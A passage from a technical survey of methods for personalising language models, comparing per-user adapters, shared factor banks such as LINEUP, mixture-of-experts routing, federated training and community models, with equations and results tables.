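Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, build a new user's adapter out of parts of existing ones. Their method, Per-Pcs, treats one layer's pair of matrices, B and A, as a "piece". The developer sorts users into 50 clusters by the content of their histories and trains an OPPU adapter for the most active consenting user in each. Every piece then gets a gate, a list of numbers g, which the developer trains for about 50 steps with everything else frozen:

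y = Wx + BAx · σ(gᵀx)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the gate so that the piece acts on inputs where it helps.

The system runs a new user's history through the model. At each layer, it compares the model's internal activity with all the gates, picks the few pieces whose gates match best, and adds a weighted average of those pieces. The result feeds into the next layer. This requires no training, and the system only needs to store which pieces the user has and their weights.

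On classification and rating tasks, Per-Pcs achieved 99.3% of OPPU's performance on average, with 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation. It did less well on film tagging, where personalisation helps most. The shared model was right 34.0% of the time, Per-Pcs 41.0% and OPPU 46.3%, so Per-Pcs achieved only 57% of OPPU's gain over the shared model. The storage saving disappears if the operator keeps each assembled adapter ready for use, which is how Sui and colleagues count storage, at 16.8 megabytes per user.

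Per-Pcs worked about as well when the sharers released only 20% of their pieces. They give away less this way, but other people's models still contain weights trained on the sharers' private histories.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces per-user training with a hypernetwork. In this method, called Profile-to-PEFT, the base model summarises the user's history, and the system adds the two past records most relevant to the request. A separate model converts this text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes those numbers and a label for one layer and one matrix, and outputs the A and B for that position. Repeating this for every position produces a complete rank-8 adapter.

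Training minimises this loss over many users:

L(θ) = − Σ log P(y | x; W + G(pᵤ; θ))

Here pᵤ is a profile made from the earlier part of user u's history, and G is the hypernetwork, with weights θ. The sum runs over the user's later records, so the hypernetwork learns to produce adapters that predict what people do next.

The system stores only each user's profile and history, from which a hypernetwork can regenerate the adapter, so it doesn't need to store weights per user. Generating an adapter takes 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train an OPPU adapter. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, which the faster generation makes up for after about 1,450 users.

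With randomly chosen users, Profile-to-PEFT and OPPU each did better on five of ten tasks. Profile-to-PEFT had higher average classification accuracy (58.0% against 56.8%) and ROUGE-1 (.322 against .301). Much of its lead on the writing tasks came from tweets and topic writing, where OPPU did worse than the unmodified base model. OPPU was clearly better at news categories (78.1% against 71.6%) and star ratings (an average error of .281 against .383). With users unlike those in the training data, Profile-to-PEFT did better on seven of the ten tasks.

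It is less clear how much of the improvement is personal. For the unusual users, classification accuracy was 53.2% with the base model and 58.1% with Profile-to-PEFT. Substituting a random user's profile reduced it only to 57.0%, while shuffling the profiles reduced it to 53.5%. The user's own profile therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain on the first test and nearly all of it on the second. The variety of people in the training data mattered more than their number. Results barely changed when the share of training users rose from 20% to 100%, but they improved steadily when the users were drawn from 50 clusters instead of 10.

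### Adapting to a cluster and then to a person

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, combine a group adapter with a very small personal adjustment. They cluster users by their histories and train one LoRA adapter per cluster. The personal part then changes the score that the cluster's model gives to each possible next token:

ℓ′ = ℓ + βU(λᵤ ⊙ Ph)

P reduces the model's internal state, h, to 128 features. Each of the user's 128 numbers, λᵤ, strengthens or weakens one feature. U turns the result into changes to the token scores, ℓ, and β sets the size of those changes. All users share P and U, so the system stores only 256 bytes and a cluster label for each person.

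To learn λᵤ, Song and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of texts. The preferred text is what the user wrote, and the other is what the cluster's model generated for the same prompt. Both texts cover the same content, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the user's style.

On headlines, CARD scored .218 on ROUGE-1 and OPPU scored .152. On tweets, they scored .521 and .498. OPPU was a weak baseline in this experiment because it barely improved on the unpersonalised model (.146 and .497). Removing the user's 128 numbers lowered CARD's headline score to .148, while removing the cluster adapter lowered it only to .207. However, human judges rated the cluster adapter by itself between 70% and 94% above the unpersonalised model on three tasks, so they evidently noticed something that ROUGE-1, a count of shared words, does not measure.

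### Remixing a shared adapter

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, train one LoRA adapter on everybody's data and then let each user recombine its parts. Leaving out scaling constants, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BcᵤA + bᵤaᵤ

The small square matrix cᵤ goes between A and B, so the features A computes can produce a different mixture of B's output patterns for each user. At rank 64, cᵤ has 4,096 numbers, compared with 524,288 for a new rank-64 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The last term is a private rank-4 adapter for each user, which covers changes that remixing B's patterns can't express.

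PLUME stores 11.4 million numbers per user, 6.8% of the 168 million in the OPPU adapters that Li and colleagues trained for comparison. They also noticed that the layers of a personal adapter tend to be very similar, so a smaller version uses one private correction for all layers plus a rank-1 correction for each, and stores 3.7 million numbers. The smaller version's quality was about the same as OPPU's. On abstracts, ROUGE-1 was .415 for OPPU, .417 for PLUME and .412 for the smaller version. On headlines, it was .238 for OPPU, .215 for PLUME and .243 for the smaller version.

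The 3.7 million numbers take up 7.4 megabytes, nearly as much as a rank-8 OPPU adapter, so the saving is less impressive than it sounds. OPPU did worse at lower ranks in Li and colleagues' tests, which partly justifies their choice of rank 64. The remixing also contributes less than the design suggests. In the smaller version, removing cᵤ reduced performance the least, and removing the private layer-by-layer corrections reduced it the most. Training time fell only from 4 hours 53 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

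### What personal adapters have in common

Sui and colleagues measured how much separately trained adapters overlap. They trained OPPU adapters for between 49 and 101 users on each of four tasks. At each adapted matrix, the update BA adds something to a list of 4,096 output numbers, and a "direction" is one pattern of change across that list. From one set of users, they found the 32 directions that the updates used most. They then took the adapters of other users and calculated what share of each update lay within those directions:

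coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

D is the held-out user's update, the columns of Q are the 32 shared directions, and ‖D‖², the update's "energy", is the sum of its squared entries. The shared directions covered between 54% and 68% of the energy, while 32 random directions would cover 0.78% (32 out of 4,096).

This doesn't yet show that people share tastes. Adapters might overlap because they all start from the same model and learn the same task. To check, Sui and colleagues pooled the users' records, assigned them at random to imaginary users with histories of the same sizes, and trained an adapter for each. They took 32 directions from these adapters and applied them to the same real users.

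| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from random mixtures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1% | 37.7% | 16.4 points |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% | 21.0 points |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% | 14.3 points |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% | 15.8 points |

Adapters that belonged to no real person therefore account for two-thirds to four-fifths of the coverage. That part of the overlap probably comes from the task, the model and the training procedure. The remaining 14 to 21 points depend on keeping each real person's records together, which is evidence that people's habits differ in shared ways.

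The figures of 54% to 68% don't measure how much of an adapter is impersonal. Two people's adapters can use the same directions in different amounts or in response to different inputs, and the measure ignores both differences. A rank-8 adapter also uses at most eight output directions at each matrix, so two adapters can use different directions from the shared set of 32. A part of the update with little energy may still have a large effect on the answers.

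In a second analysis, Sui and colleagues tested whether a direction that helps with one of a person's requests also helps with their others. They measured how strengthening each of eight shared directions would affect the loss on different requests. For news categories, the rankings of the directions had a correlation of .40 between two requests from the same person and .06 between requests from different people. For film tags, the correlations were .15 and .01. The directions that help a person are therefore somewhat consistent, but 61% of the variation on news and 83% on films was between requests from the same person.

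### How LINEUP works

These results led Sui and colleagues to design LINEUP, which learns shared parts from the start instead of extracting them from finished adapters. It has a bank of 32 "factors", each a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices of every layer. The developer trains the factors and the rules for choosing between them together, using data from many users, and no factor is assigned to a particular user.

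LINEUP chooses factors in two steps. It first converts the user's history into a list of numbers, eᵤ, and gives every factor a score from it. The highest-scoring factors become the candidates, 4 for the classification and rating tasks and 16 for the writing tasks. It then adjusts the scores according to the request, whose own list of numbers is eₓ:

z = W_H eᵤ + λW_Q eₓ

W_H and W_Q are learned matrices, and λ sets how much weight the request gets. LINEUP activates the four candidates with the highest adjusted scores and adds their weighted average to the model. A bank of 32 candidates allows 35,960 sets of four, each with adjustable weights, so a small number of shared candidates can produce many adapters. On classification there are only four candidates, so the request changes their weights but not which ones are active.

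The only part that LINEUP fits to an individual is a code of eight numbers, cᵤ. It shifts the model's internal state h at one to three of the middle layers:

h′ = h + Vcᵤ

Each of these layers has its own matrix V, which all users share. LINEUP estimates the code from the history and then improves it with ten training steps on the user's records. These steps include a penalty for moving the code far from the estimate.

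Each user's code takes 16 bytes. The shared parts take 151 megabytes, so LINEUP needs less storage than OPPU from the 17th user onwards. For a billion users, the codes take 16 gigabytes, compared with OPPU's 8.4 petabytes. This count excludes the data LINEUP needs to choose factors, which is either the user's history or the 32 scores derived from it. Storing the scores would add 64 bytes per user.

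### What LINEUP gained

Sui and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B with OPPU's test users, who have long histories. The figures are averages over three runs. Per-Pcs has no published configuration for news categories.

| Task and metric | Shared model | Retrieval | OPPU | Per-Pcs | Profile-to-PEFT | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | .470 | .552 | .619 | .503 | .521 | .645 |
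| News categories (accuracy) | .783 | .817 | .801 | – | .804 | .822 |
| Product ratings (MAE) | .221 | .216 | .181 | .217 | .215 | .152 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | .186 | .198 | .216 | .187 | .213 | .222 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | .477 | .504 | .535 | .482 | .518 | .564 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | .520 | .561 | .564 | .522 | .548 | .594 |

LINEUP had the best average on every task. It also beat OPPU on three tasks with longer texts, including product reviews, where ROUGE-1 was .402 against .346. Some of the leads are small or uncertain. Ratings, titles and tweets have only about one test question per user. PerFit, which shifts the model's internal state by a shared amount and a personal one, scored .818 on news categories. LINEUP's lead there is smaller than the variation between its own runs. On film tagging, one of the larger tests, LINEUP led PerFit by 1.3 percentage points.

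Per-Pcs and Profile-to-PEFT did much worse against OPPU here than in their developers' own experiments. For Profile-to-PEFT, the choice of users probably explains the difference. OPPU's personal adapters learn more from a long history, while Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork reduces every history to a short profile. The two methods would therefore be about equal for ordinary users, and OPPU would be better for those with the longest histories.

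### How much of a personal adapter is personal?

Sui and colleagues also tested LINEUP with parts removed. On film tags, the shared model alone scored 47.0%. Adding the factors raised the score to 63.4%, then adding the estimated code raised it to 63.9%, and fitting the code to the user's records raised it to 64.5%. The factors accounted for 94% of the total gain without any training on the person. On paper titles, they accounted for 83%.

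For tasks like these, a system has to learn very few numbers from scratch for each person. People can still differ, because each person's history determines which of the shared factors they get. When Sui and colleagues replaced the candidates with a random set for each user, accuracy on film tags fell to 49.7%. The current request matters as well, since leaving it out of the scores reduced accuracy to 58.5%. The ablations don't test LINEUP with somebody else's history, which would be the best way to separate personal from general improvement.

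The tasks also favour sharing. People can differ in only a limited number of ways when they choose a label or star rating, and scores on the writing tasks depend heavily on the topic. Each task has its own factor bank, and nobody has tested whether one code could describe a person's habits across films, emails and work documents. The results therefore provide little evidence about a person's values or their voice in a long letter.

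They don't cover facts about a person. Eight numbers of two bytes each hold 128 bits, which is less information than five random eight-digit numbers contain. A code that small can't store a person's address, colleagues and medical history, so an assistant that needs these facts must get them another way, such as through retrieval. The code's small size should also limit what it could reveal if stolen.

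Shared parts may also work badly for unusual people, because they can only express differences that occurred among the training users. A private adapter can learn other differences if it has enough data from that person.

### New users with little history

A new user has too few records to train a good adapter, so they should benefit most from sharing. Sui and colleagues tested this by limiting users' histories to between 1 and 32 records. On news categorisation, the shared model with no personalisation was 78.3% accurate. With one record per user, OPPU reached 79.3% and LINEUP 80.6%, but retrieval scored only 75.0% and PerFit 67.9%. Some kinds of personalisation are therefore worse than none when there is almost no data on the user. Retrieval did not overtake the shared model until users had more than 16 records.

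A higher headline score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned an individual's style. LINEUP scored .219 with a single past headline and .222 with the full history, which averages 270 headlines. OPPU scored .215 and .216. A model can't learn much about a journalist's style from one headline, so most of the improvement over the shared model's .186 must come from something that journalists have in common. The results for news categories showed more sign of learning about individuals. LINEUP's F1, which weights rare and common categories equally, rose from .560 with one record to .621 with all of them, compared with .536 for the shared model.

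The other methods show a similar pattern. CARD scored .216 on headlines with five records and peaked at about ten records. Its score on tweets fell when histories grew long, perhaps because longer histories contained more irrelevant material. Per-Pcs did best relative to OPPU for people with fewer than 20 records, though that comparison used only ten users for each range of history lengths.

Someone with no history could describe themselves instead. Tan, Zhang and colleagues tried this on two datasets that include a written description of each person's background and personality. GPT-4o rated how well the answers suited the person, from 1 to 5. On Reddit posts, the adapters that Profile-to-PEFT made from these descriptions scored 2.21, compared with 1.77 for putting the description in the prompt and 1.71 for the base model. On replies to news articles, the scores were 2.03, 1.80 and 1.86,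 in the same order. The adapters did better than the descriptions alone, but GPT-4o still rated their answers a poor fit on average.

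## What does a mixture-of-experts add, and do experts come to stand for people or groups?

LINEUP, which activates a few shared factors for each user and request, is one form of mixture-of-experts. Developers mostly use mixture-of-experts to make models larger without much more computation per token. People who want to customise models are interested in it because particular experts might come to serve particular users or groups. Whether they do depends on how the developer trains the experts and the router.

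### How the layer works

In an ordinary model, most layers contain a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's internal state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several parallel networks, the experts, and a router. For a token with internal state x, the router computes a score for every expert:

u = Rx

R is a learned matrix with one row per expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

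pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x)

Both sums include only the k chosen experts. *LD-MoLE* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this standard form, then replaces the fixed k with a number that varies from token to token.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 0.5, 1 and −1. The layer runs only experts 1 and 3, which have the highest scores. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, expert 1 gets a weight of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and expert 3 gets 0.27. If expert 1 outputs 10 for some feature and expert 3 outputs 2, the layer outputs 7.8. Some models convert all four scores into weights before dropping the two lowest, which would give experts 1 and 3 weights of 0.61 and 0.22.

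Each layer has its own router, which chooses experts separately for each token, so one short paragraph can use most of the experts in a model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 for each token. It therefore uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, although the server must hold all 30 billion in memory.

The router's only input is the token's internal state, which depends on the text so far. A user can therefore affect the routing only through the text, unless the developer gives different people different routers.

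### Why load balancing works against specialisation

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training and become better still, while the rest go to waste. To prevent this, developers commonly add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss:

L = E Σ FᵢPᵢ

Here E is the number of experts, Fᵢ is the share of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With four experts and k = 2, if tokens are spread evenly, each F is 0.5 and each P is 0.25, so the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 2. If every token goes to the same two experts with equal weights, the penalty is 4.

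This is a problem for anyone who wants an expert to represent a minority. If a group writes 5% of the training text, an expert used only for that group would receive 5% of tokens, not the 50% it would get from an even split between two experts. The penalty therefore pushes the router to send it other people's text as well. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRA-Mixer* that such penalties spread use too evenly across experts, regardless of what the input means. They propose a second term intended to encourage more decisive choices.

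Balance and specialisation can coexist to some extent, because the penalty applies to a whole batch. A router could send all the mathematics to one pair of experts and all the poetry to another, and still be balanced if the batch contained equal amounts of each. But Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, discuss earlier work in which balancing over small batches removed any difference in expert use between topics. They suggest that small batches are too uniform, so what the tokens in a batch have in common changes from one batch to the next, and the router never learns which differences are informative.

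### Three designs with the same name

The experts inside a pretrained model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B acquire their roles from general training text, and nobody assigns them to a group. A developer can also start from an ordinary frozen model and use several LoRA adapters as the experts. A learned router then mixes their corrections:

y = Wx + Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢx

In a looser sense of mixture-of-experts, the experts can be whole language models that a base model draws on, each trained on the writing of one community. Such a system chooses between models for an entire request, rather than between sub-networks for each token.

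LoRA experts and community models let the developer decide in advance what each expert is for. *LoRA-Mixer*, for example, can train each adapter only on examples labelled with that adapter's subject, and then train the router. It can also use adapters that other people have published.

### One expert per value

*MAPES* (2026) does the same with values. It trains one LoRA adapter for each value and divides the preference data among them, so each example adjusts only one adapter. The prompt names the value and gives a target score from 1 to 5, which lets a user ask for more or less of that value.

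Most pairs of answers differ in several ways at once, so *MAPES* gives more weight to pairs that isolate the target value:

w = (g / average g) × (1 + γ max(e, 0))

The gap g is how far the two answers differ on the target value, e is the amount by which g exceeds their average gap on the other values, and γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a pair differs by 3 on honesty, the target value, and by an average of 1 on the other values. If the usual gap on honesty is 2 and γ is 0.5, the pair's weight is 1.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 3. A pair that differed by 3 on every value would get a weight of 1.5.

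A person usually cares about several values, and training a new adapter for every combination would take a lot of computation. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) keeps a set of LoRA adapters frozen as experts and trains a very small router for each weighting of the objectives. Each router combines the few adapters whose weightings are closest to its own. These routers can vary the mixture with the input and across parts of the network, whereas Personalized Soups applies one fixed average to everything the user asks.

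We know what each of these experts is for because the developer decided it beforehand, but the label describes the expert's training data rather than what it learned. An "honesty" adapter has learned whatever distinguished the preferred answers in its share of the data, which may include their length or tone.

### Shared and private experts

LoRA experts can also separate what a person shares with others from what is particular to them. The methods that do this use federated training, in which many devices train adapters together without pooling their texts. Each device trains an adapter on its own data and sends the adapter's weights to a server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back to every device as the starting point for the next round. This basic procedure, called federated averaging, gives everyone the same adapter.

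In *On-Device Collaborative Language Modeling via a Mixture of Generalists and Specialists*, Fan, Messmer and colleagues (2025) give each user a "generalist" adapter and one or more "specialists". The server averages only the generalists. The specialists and the router stay on the device, where the router sets each adapter's weight for each token. The adapters learn from the user's training text, while the router learns from a separate, smaller sample of the kind of text the user will need. The router is updated less often than the adapters because it has few parameters and overfits easily.

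The table gives perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The four "users" in each experiment were four languages or four categories of text. In the news experiments, each user trained on one subject, but the test covered all four.

| Data and base model | Own data only | Federated averaging | Two private experts | Two shared experts | One of each |
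|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, GPT-2 | 54.4 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 58.3 | 47.2 |
| Types of text, GPT-2 | 27.0 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Types of text, Llama 3.2 1B | 20.2 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 20.2 | 18.4 |
| News, mixed test, GPT-2 | 41.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| News, mixed test, Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0 | 15.9 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |

The arrangement with one shared and one private expert came first only once but was never far behind the best. That makes it a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know how much users have in common, although plain federated averaging did better on both news tests. In the language experiment, two private experts with a router cut perplexity from 54.4 to 46.4 even though the users shared nothing, so the gain there came from routing rather than collaboration.

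The private specialists helped most where there was enough text to train them. Models for users with a lot of data kept improving as the number of specialists increased from one to three to seven. For users with little data, the generalist limited overfitting. In the first layer, the router mostly sent function words such as "and" and "the" to the generalist. In the last layer, technical terms in the mathematics and programming text went mainly to the specialists. Sending only the generalist also halved the data each device had to exchange.

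Bian, Wang and colleagues, in *FedALT*, object to starting each round from an average, because averaging can undo what a device has just learned. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, federated averaging did worse than training alone on four of eight tasks. FedALT lets each client keep its own adapter from round to round and adds a frozen "rest-of-world" adapter, the average of everyone else's:

y = Wx + α(x)B₁A₁x + (1 − α(x))B₂A₂x

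B₁A₁ is the client's individual adapter, and B₂A₂ is the adapter from the rest of the world. For each input x, a small private mixer computes a number α(x) between 0 and 1. Between rounds, the client trains only its individual adapter and the mixer.

Each of the eight clients had a different language task, such as detecting paraphrases or analysing sentiment. FedALT averaged 67.6 points across the tasks, compared with 62.9 when each client trained alone, 62.2 for federated averaging and 65.2 for the best competing method. When clients also trained the rest-of-world adapter on their own data, the average fell to 65.8 or lower. One task, converting structured data to text, scored highest without collaboration. On a smaller model, FedALT's average fell from 48.1 with eight clients to 47.3 with 16, each of which had about half as much data.

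FedALT's results are good despite a flaw in its averaging. The server averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, which causes the same mismatch as in model merging. With seven other clients, the product of the two averages has 49 terms, and only seven of them combine matrices that were trained together. The individual adapters never restart from a common point, so nothing keeps A and B matrices from different clients compatible.

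The two methods also differ in privacy. Fan and colleagues keep the specialists on the device, but a FedALT client uploads its individual adapter after every round, so the user must trust the server with whatever the adapter has memorised.

Neither set of experiments shows how well these methods would work for individual people. A French speaker and a German speaker need very different predictions, as do a client that detects paraphrases and one that summarises. Two colleagues who write similar emails in the same language differ much less, so their private experts would have less to learn.

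### Consulting community models

Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses whole models as its experts, each a small language model trained further on text from one community. A larger base model uses their output in one of three modes, one for each kind of pluralism. Suppose again that someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

In Overton mode, every community model writes a comment on the question, and the base model summarises the comments in one answer. In steerable mode, the user names a perspective, the base model selects the comment that fits it best, and it writes an answer guided by that comment. In distributional mode, the base model works out the probability of each answer once for each comment, and the system averages the results:

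P(y | x) = Σ αₖPₖ(y | x)

Pₖ is the set of probabilities obtained with community k's comment, and αₖ is that community's weight. If the communities make up 60% and 40% of the city and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for supporting the ban, the combined probability is 0.58.

A developer can add a neglected community by training one more small model, without changing the base model. But Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that no choice of weights can represent a community that has no model. The weights also need a justification. If the two communities' models in the example had equal weight, support for the ban would be 50%. Splitting the supporters' model into two similar ones, and again weighting every model equally, would raise it to 63% without anyone changing their mind.

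The main objection is that a community model may not represent its community. It learns from people who publish or post, who may be unlike the members who don't, and a forum's or newspaper's readership is partly self-selected. A model can also be accurate for the whole population while being badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal groups, of whom 80% and 20% prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50% overall. Modular Pluralism also did poorly when Suh and colleagues tested it on the survey answers of American groups. Anyone who wants to use a community model to speak for its members should therefore test it against their answers first.

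### Looking for preferences inside the experts

Developers assign the roles of LoRA experts and community models, but researchers have to find out what the experts in a pretrained mixture-of-experts do. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, University of Copenhagen, 2026) studies this in three models: OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B.

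Islam and colleagues customised the models on a dataset that pairs each request with a written preference and an answer by GPT-4 Turbo that follows it. The preferences concern style, the reader's background knowledge, how informative the answer should be, and harmlessness. The team first trained only the routers and counted how often each expert was chosen. They then froze the routers and trained only the most-used experts in each layer, as many as the layer runs for one token. Load balancing in pretraining had discouraged specialisation, so they wanted the routers to find the relevant experts before those experts were changed. Both stages used LoRA.

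The comparison models were dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. Before training, Qwen3 scored 0.31 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, for new preferences in the same written format. Router training raised this to 0.35 and expert training to 0.37. A dense model with 3 billion weights, about as many as Qwen3 uses per token, reached 0.35 after training, and one with 32 billion reached 0.37. Router training left Mixtral's ROUGE-L score at 0.22, but expert training raised it to 0.25. OLMoE reached 0.32, just ahead of a dense model with one billion weights (0.31) but behind one with seven billion (0.34).

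So mixture-of-experts models can be customised about as well as dense ones for the same computation per token, and sometimes better. It is unclear how much of this is due to the design, because the models had different training data and Qwen3 belongs to a later generation than the dense models. The gains were also smaller on two benchmarks where the model must infer preferences from a user's history, LaMP and a related one with longer texts. On LaMP headlines, Qwen3's ROUGE-L fell from 0.14 to 0.13.

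Islam and colleagues then compared each customised model with its original by training a crosscoder on one middle layer. A crosscoder learns a large dictionary of features, which are patterns of internal activity, and uses a few of them at a time to reconstruct the activity of both models. Each feature has a separate strength in each model. The researchers called a feature personalised if it was at least five times as strong in the customised model as in the original. They found 157 such features out of 65,536 in Qwen3, 132 out of 131,072 in Mixtral, and 111 out of 65,536 in OLMoE.

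Another language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. One Qwen3 feature, for instance, responded to words about the reader's expertise, such as "background" and "advanced". About half of OLMoE's features concerned style, while background knowledge was the largest category in the other two models. The descriptions were only moderately reliable: when a language model used them to predict which texts would activate a feature, its F1 was between 0.63 and 0.70, though it did better on strong activations. The crosscoders also did not capture 20% to 35% of the variation in the models' activity.

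In OLMoE and Qwen3, 85% and 82% of the personalised features responded mainly to the preference stated in the prompt. Mixtral was the only model in which a large share, 41%, responded mainly to the answer. Most of what the crosscoders found in OLMoE and Qwen3 is therefore a useful improvement in reading descriptions of what the user wants, rather than a record of a person or group in the weights.

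To connect features with experts, Islam and colleagues looked for the expert that the router chose more often on tokens where a feature was active than on other tokens. In Qwen3, the expertise feature's leading expert handled 52% of the feature's tokens, compared with 6% if the router used all 128 experts evenly. Different features generally had different experts, with a distinctiveness of 0.94 out of 1. That is weak evidence of a link between features and experts, because assigning each feature to one of the 128 experts at random would score about 0.99. The stability score of 0.81 is better evidence, because it shows that the same expert tended to come up when they resampled the examples.

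They tested the features and the experts by intervening on the models. In one experiment, they replaced the customised model's activity at the chosen layer with the original model's, then added back only the personalised features. This brought the next-token probabilities closer to the fully customised model's than adding back the same number of other, equally often active features did. In the other, they raised the original model's router scores for the experts linked to one type of preference, such as style, by two standard deviations. This brought its output closer to the customised model's than favouring the same number of random experts did.

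The interventions show that the features and experts have some causal effect. Islam and colleagues also describe the experts as necessary for personalised behaviour, but they would have had to switch the experts off to show this. The comparison with random experts also does not show that the "style" experts affect style more than they affect, say, the assumed level of knowledge.

### Do experts specialise at all?

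Other work gives reasons to doubt that experts have clear roles. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on exam questions from nine fields, including law, mathematics and medicine. In OLMoE, any two fields typically shared seven or eight of their eight most-used experts in a layer. Two to five experts per layer formed a "standing committee" that received up to 70% of the router's total weight regardless of the subject. These experts handled words like "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to a changing set of others. *MoE Lens* (2026) likewise found some specialisation by subject but heavy reliance on a few experts.

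Blocking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts. By default, they also recorded routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, so some of the overlap between fields may come from the format.

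Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain why routing is hard to interpret. The router multiplies each token's internal state by a fixed matrix R, so the scores of two tokens with states x₁ and x₂ differ by R(x₁ − x₂). Tokens with similar states must get similar scores, but tokens with different states can too, if R maps the difference close to zero. An expert's role therefore depends on how the model represents text, which need not match categories that people find meaningful.

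In one test, researchers passed solutions to 30 mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Two writers' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as one writer's solutions to different problems. In another test, they asked a model to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, a difference similar to a user's preference about style. The model used nearly the same experts while reading the two prompts. For pairs of prompts like this, expert use sometimes stayed similar while the model wrote its answers and sometimes diverged sharply, and the prompts did not indicate which would happen.

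This is a problem for the Copenhagen results, because the links between features and experts in OLMoE and Qwen3 come mostly from tokens in the prompt. Those experts may help the model recognise a preference without being the ones that apply it in the response.

The two sets of findings are compatible, though, because a few experts could handle most of the processing in every conversation while some of the others respond to particular kinds of preference. Islam and colleagues measured how much more often an expert was used when a feature was active, which leaves out experts that are used all the time. They had also trained the routers on preferences, while the sceptical studies mostly examined models as released.

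Evidence about groups comes from languages, which should be easy for experts to separate. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, trained OLMoE further on 35 billion tokens spread evenly over seven languages. Routing in the early and middle layers became more diffuse, and clear differences between languages appeared mainly in the final layers, although the researchers had expected experts to separate by language. Even in the final layers, shared vocabulary predicted similar routing better than language family did. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had similar routing, while English and Dutch are related but share about 9% and had different routing.

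The final-layer experts were still useful. Khandelwal and colleagues adapted the model to a less common language by training the experts most associated with a related language, along with a few shared experts that all languages used. This changed under 2% of the weights and was competitive with training the final layers in full. Leaving out the shared experts gave worse results, so the "language experts" relied on them.

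If experts don't correspond neatly to languages, there is little reason to expect them to correspond to conservatives, nurses or a particular user. The Copenhagen study doesn't show that they do, because its preferences were written descriptions of types of reader and none of its training data came from real individuals. A better test would be to train a model on many people's histories and check whether one person's texts on different subjects share more experts than different people's texts on the same subject.

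Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research in which the pattern of expert use leaked the content of users' queries, so operators should treat routing records as private data.

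## When is changing the weights better than describing the user in the prompt?

An adapter needs training, storage and special serving software, while a description of the user is only text, so changing the weights is worthwhile only if it brings a clear improvement. In OPPU's original experiments, retrieval beat the adapter on five of the seven tasks, though combining the two usually worked best. Models now follow instructions much better than Llama-2-7B, the model OPPU used, which should help prompting more than adapters.

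### What a frozen model gains from knowing the user

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) measures the gain from matching responses to users. The baseline always uses the model whose responses have the highest estimated value to users on average. Zervas compares it with routers that, unlike those inside a mixture-of-experts, choose between finished responses from several models. A router given only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against the baseline, and one also given the user's preferences had 65%. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so 11 of the 15 points gained came from using the user's preferences.

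Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt did about as well as the personalised router, and combining the two did better still. Prompting also takes less compute, because the router needs several models to write full answers before it can choose one. Picking a model beforehand worked less well, because the router had to predict what each one would write. Neither method changes any weights for the user, so the study sets a standard for adapters to beat but doesn't compare either method with them directly.

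Zervas predicts each strategy's win rate from estimates of users' preferences, so the win rates are only as accurate as those estimates. The personalised router also relies on the user's preferences, and if it shares an error with the scoring, the 65% figure is too high. Eldagla and colleagues checked their predictions against people's actual choices and found almost no benefit from personal coefficients, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of Zervas's gain.

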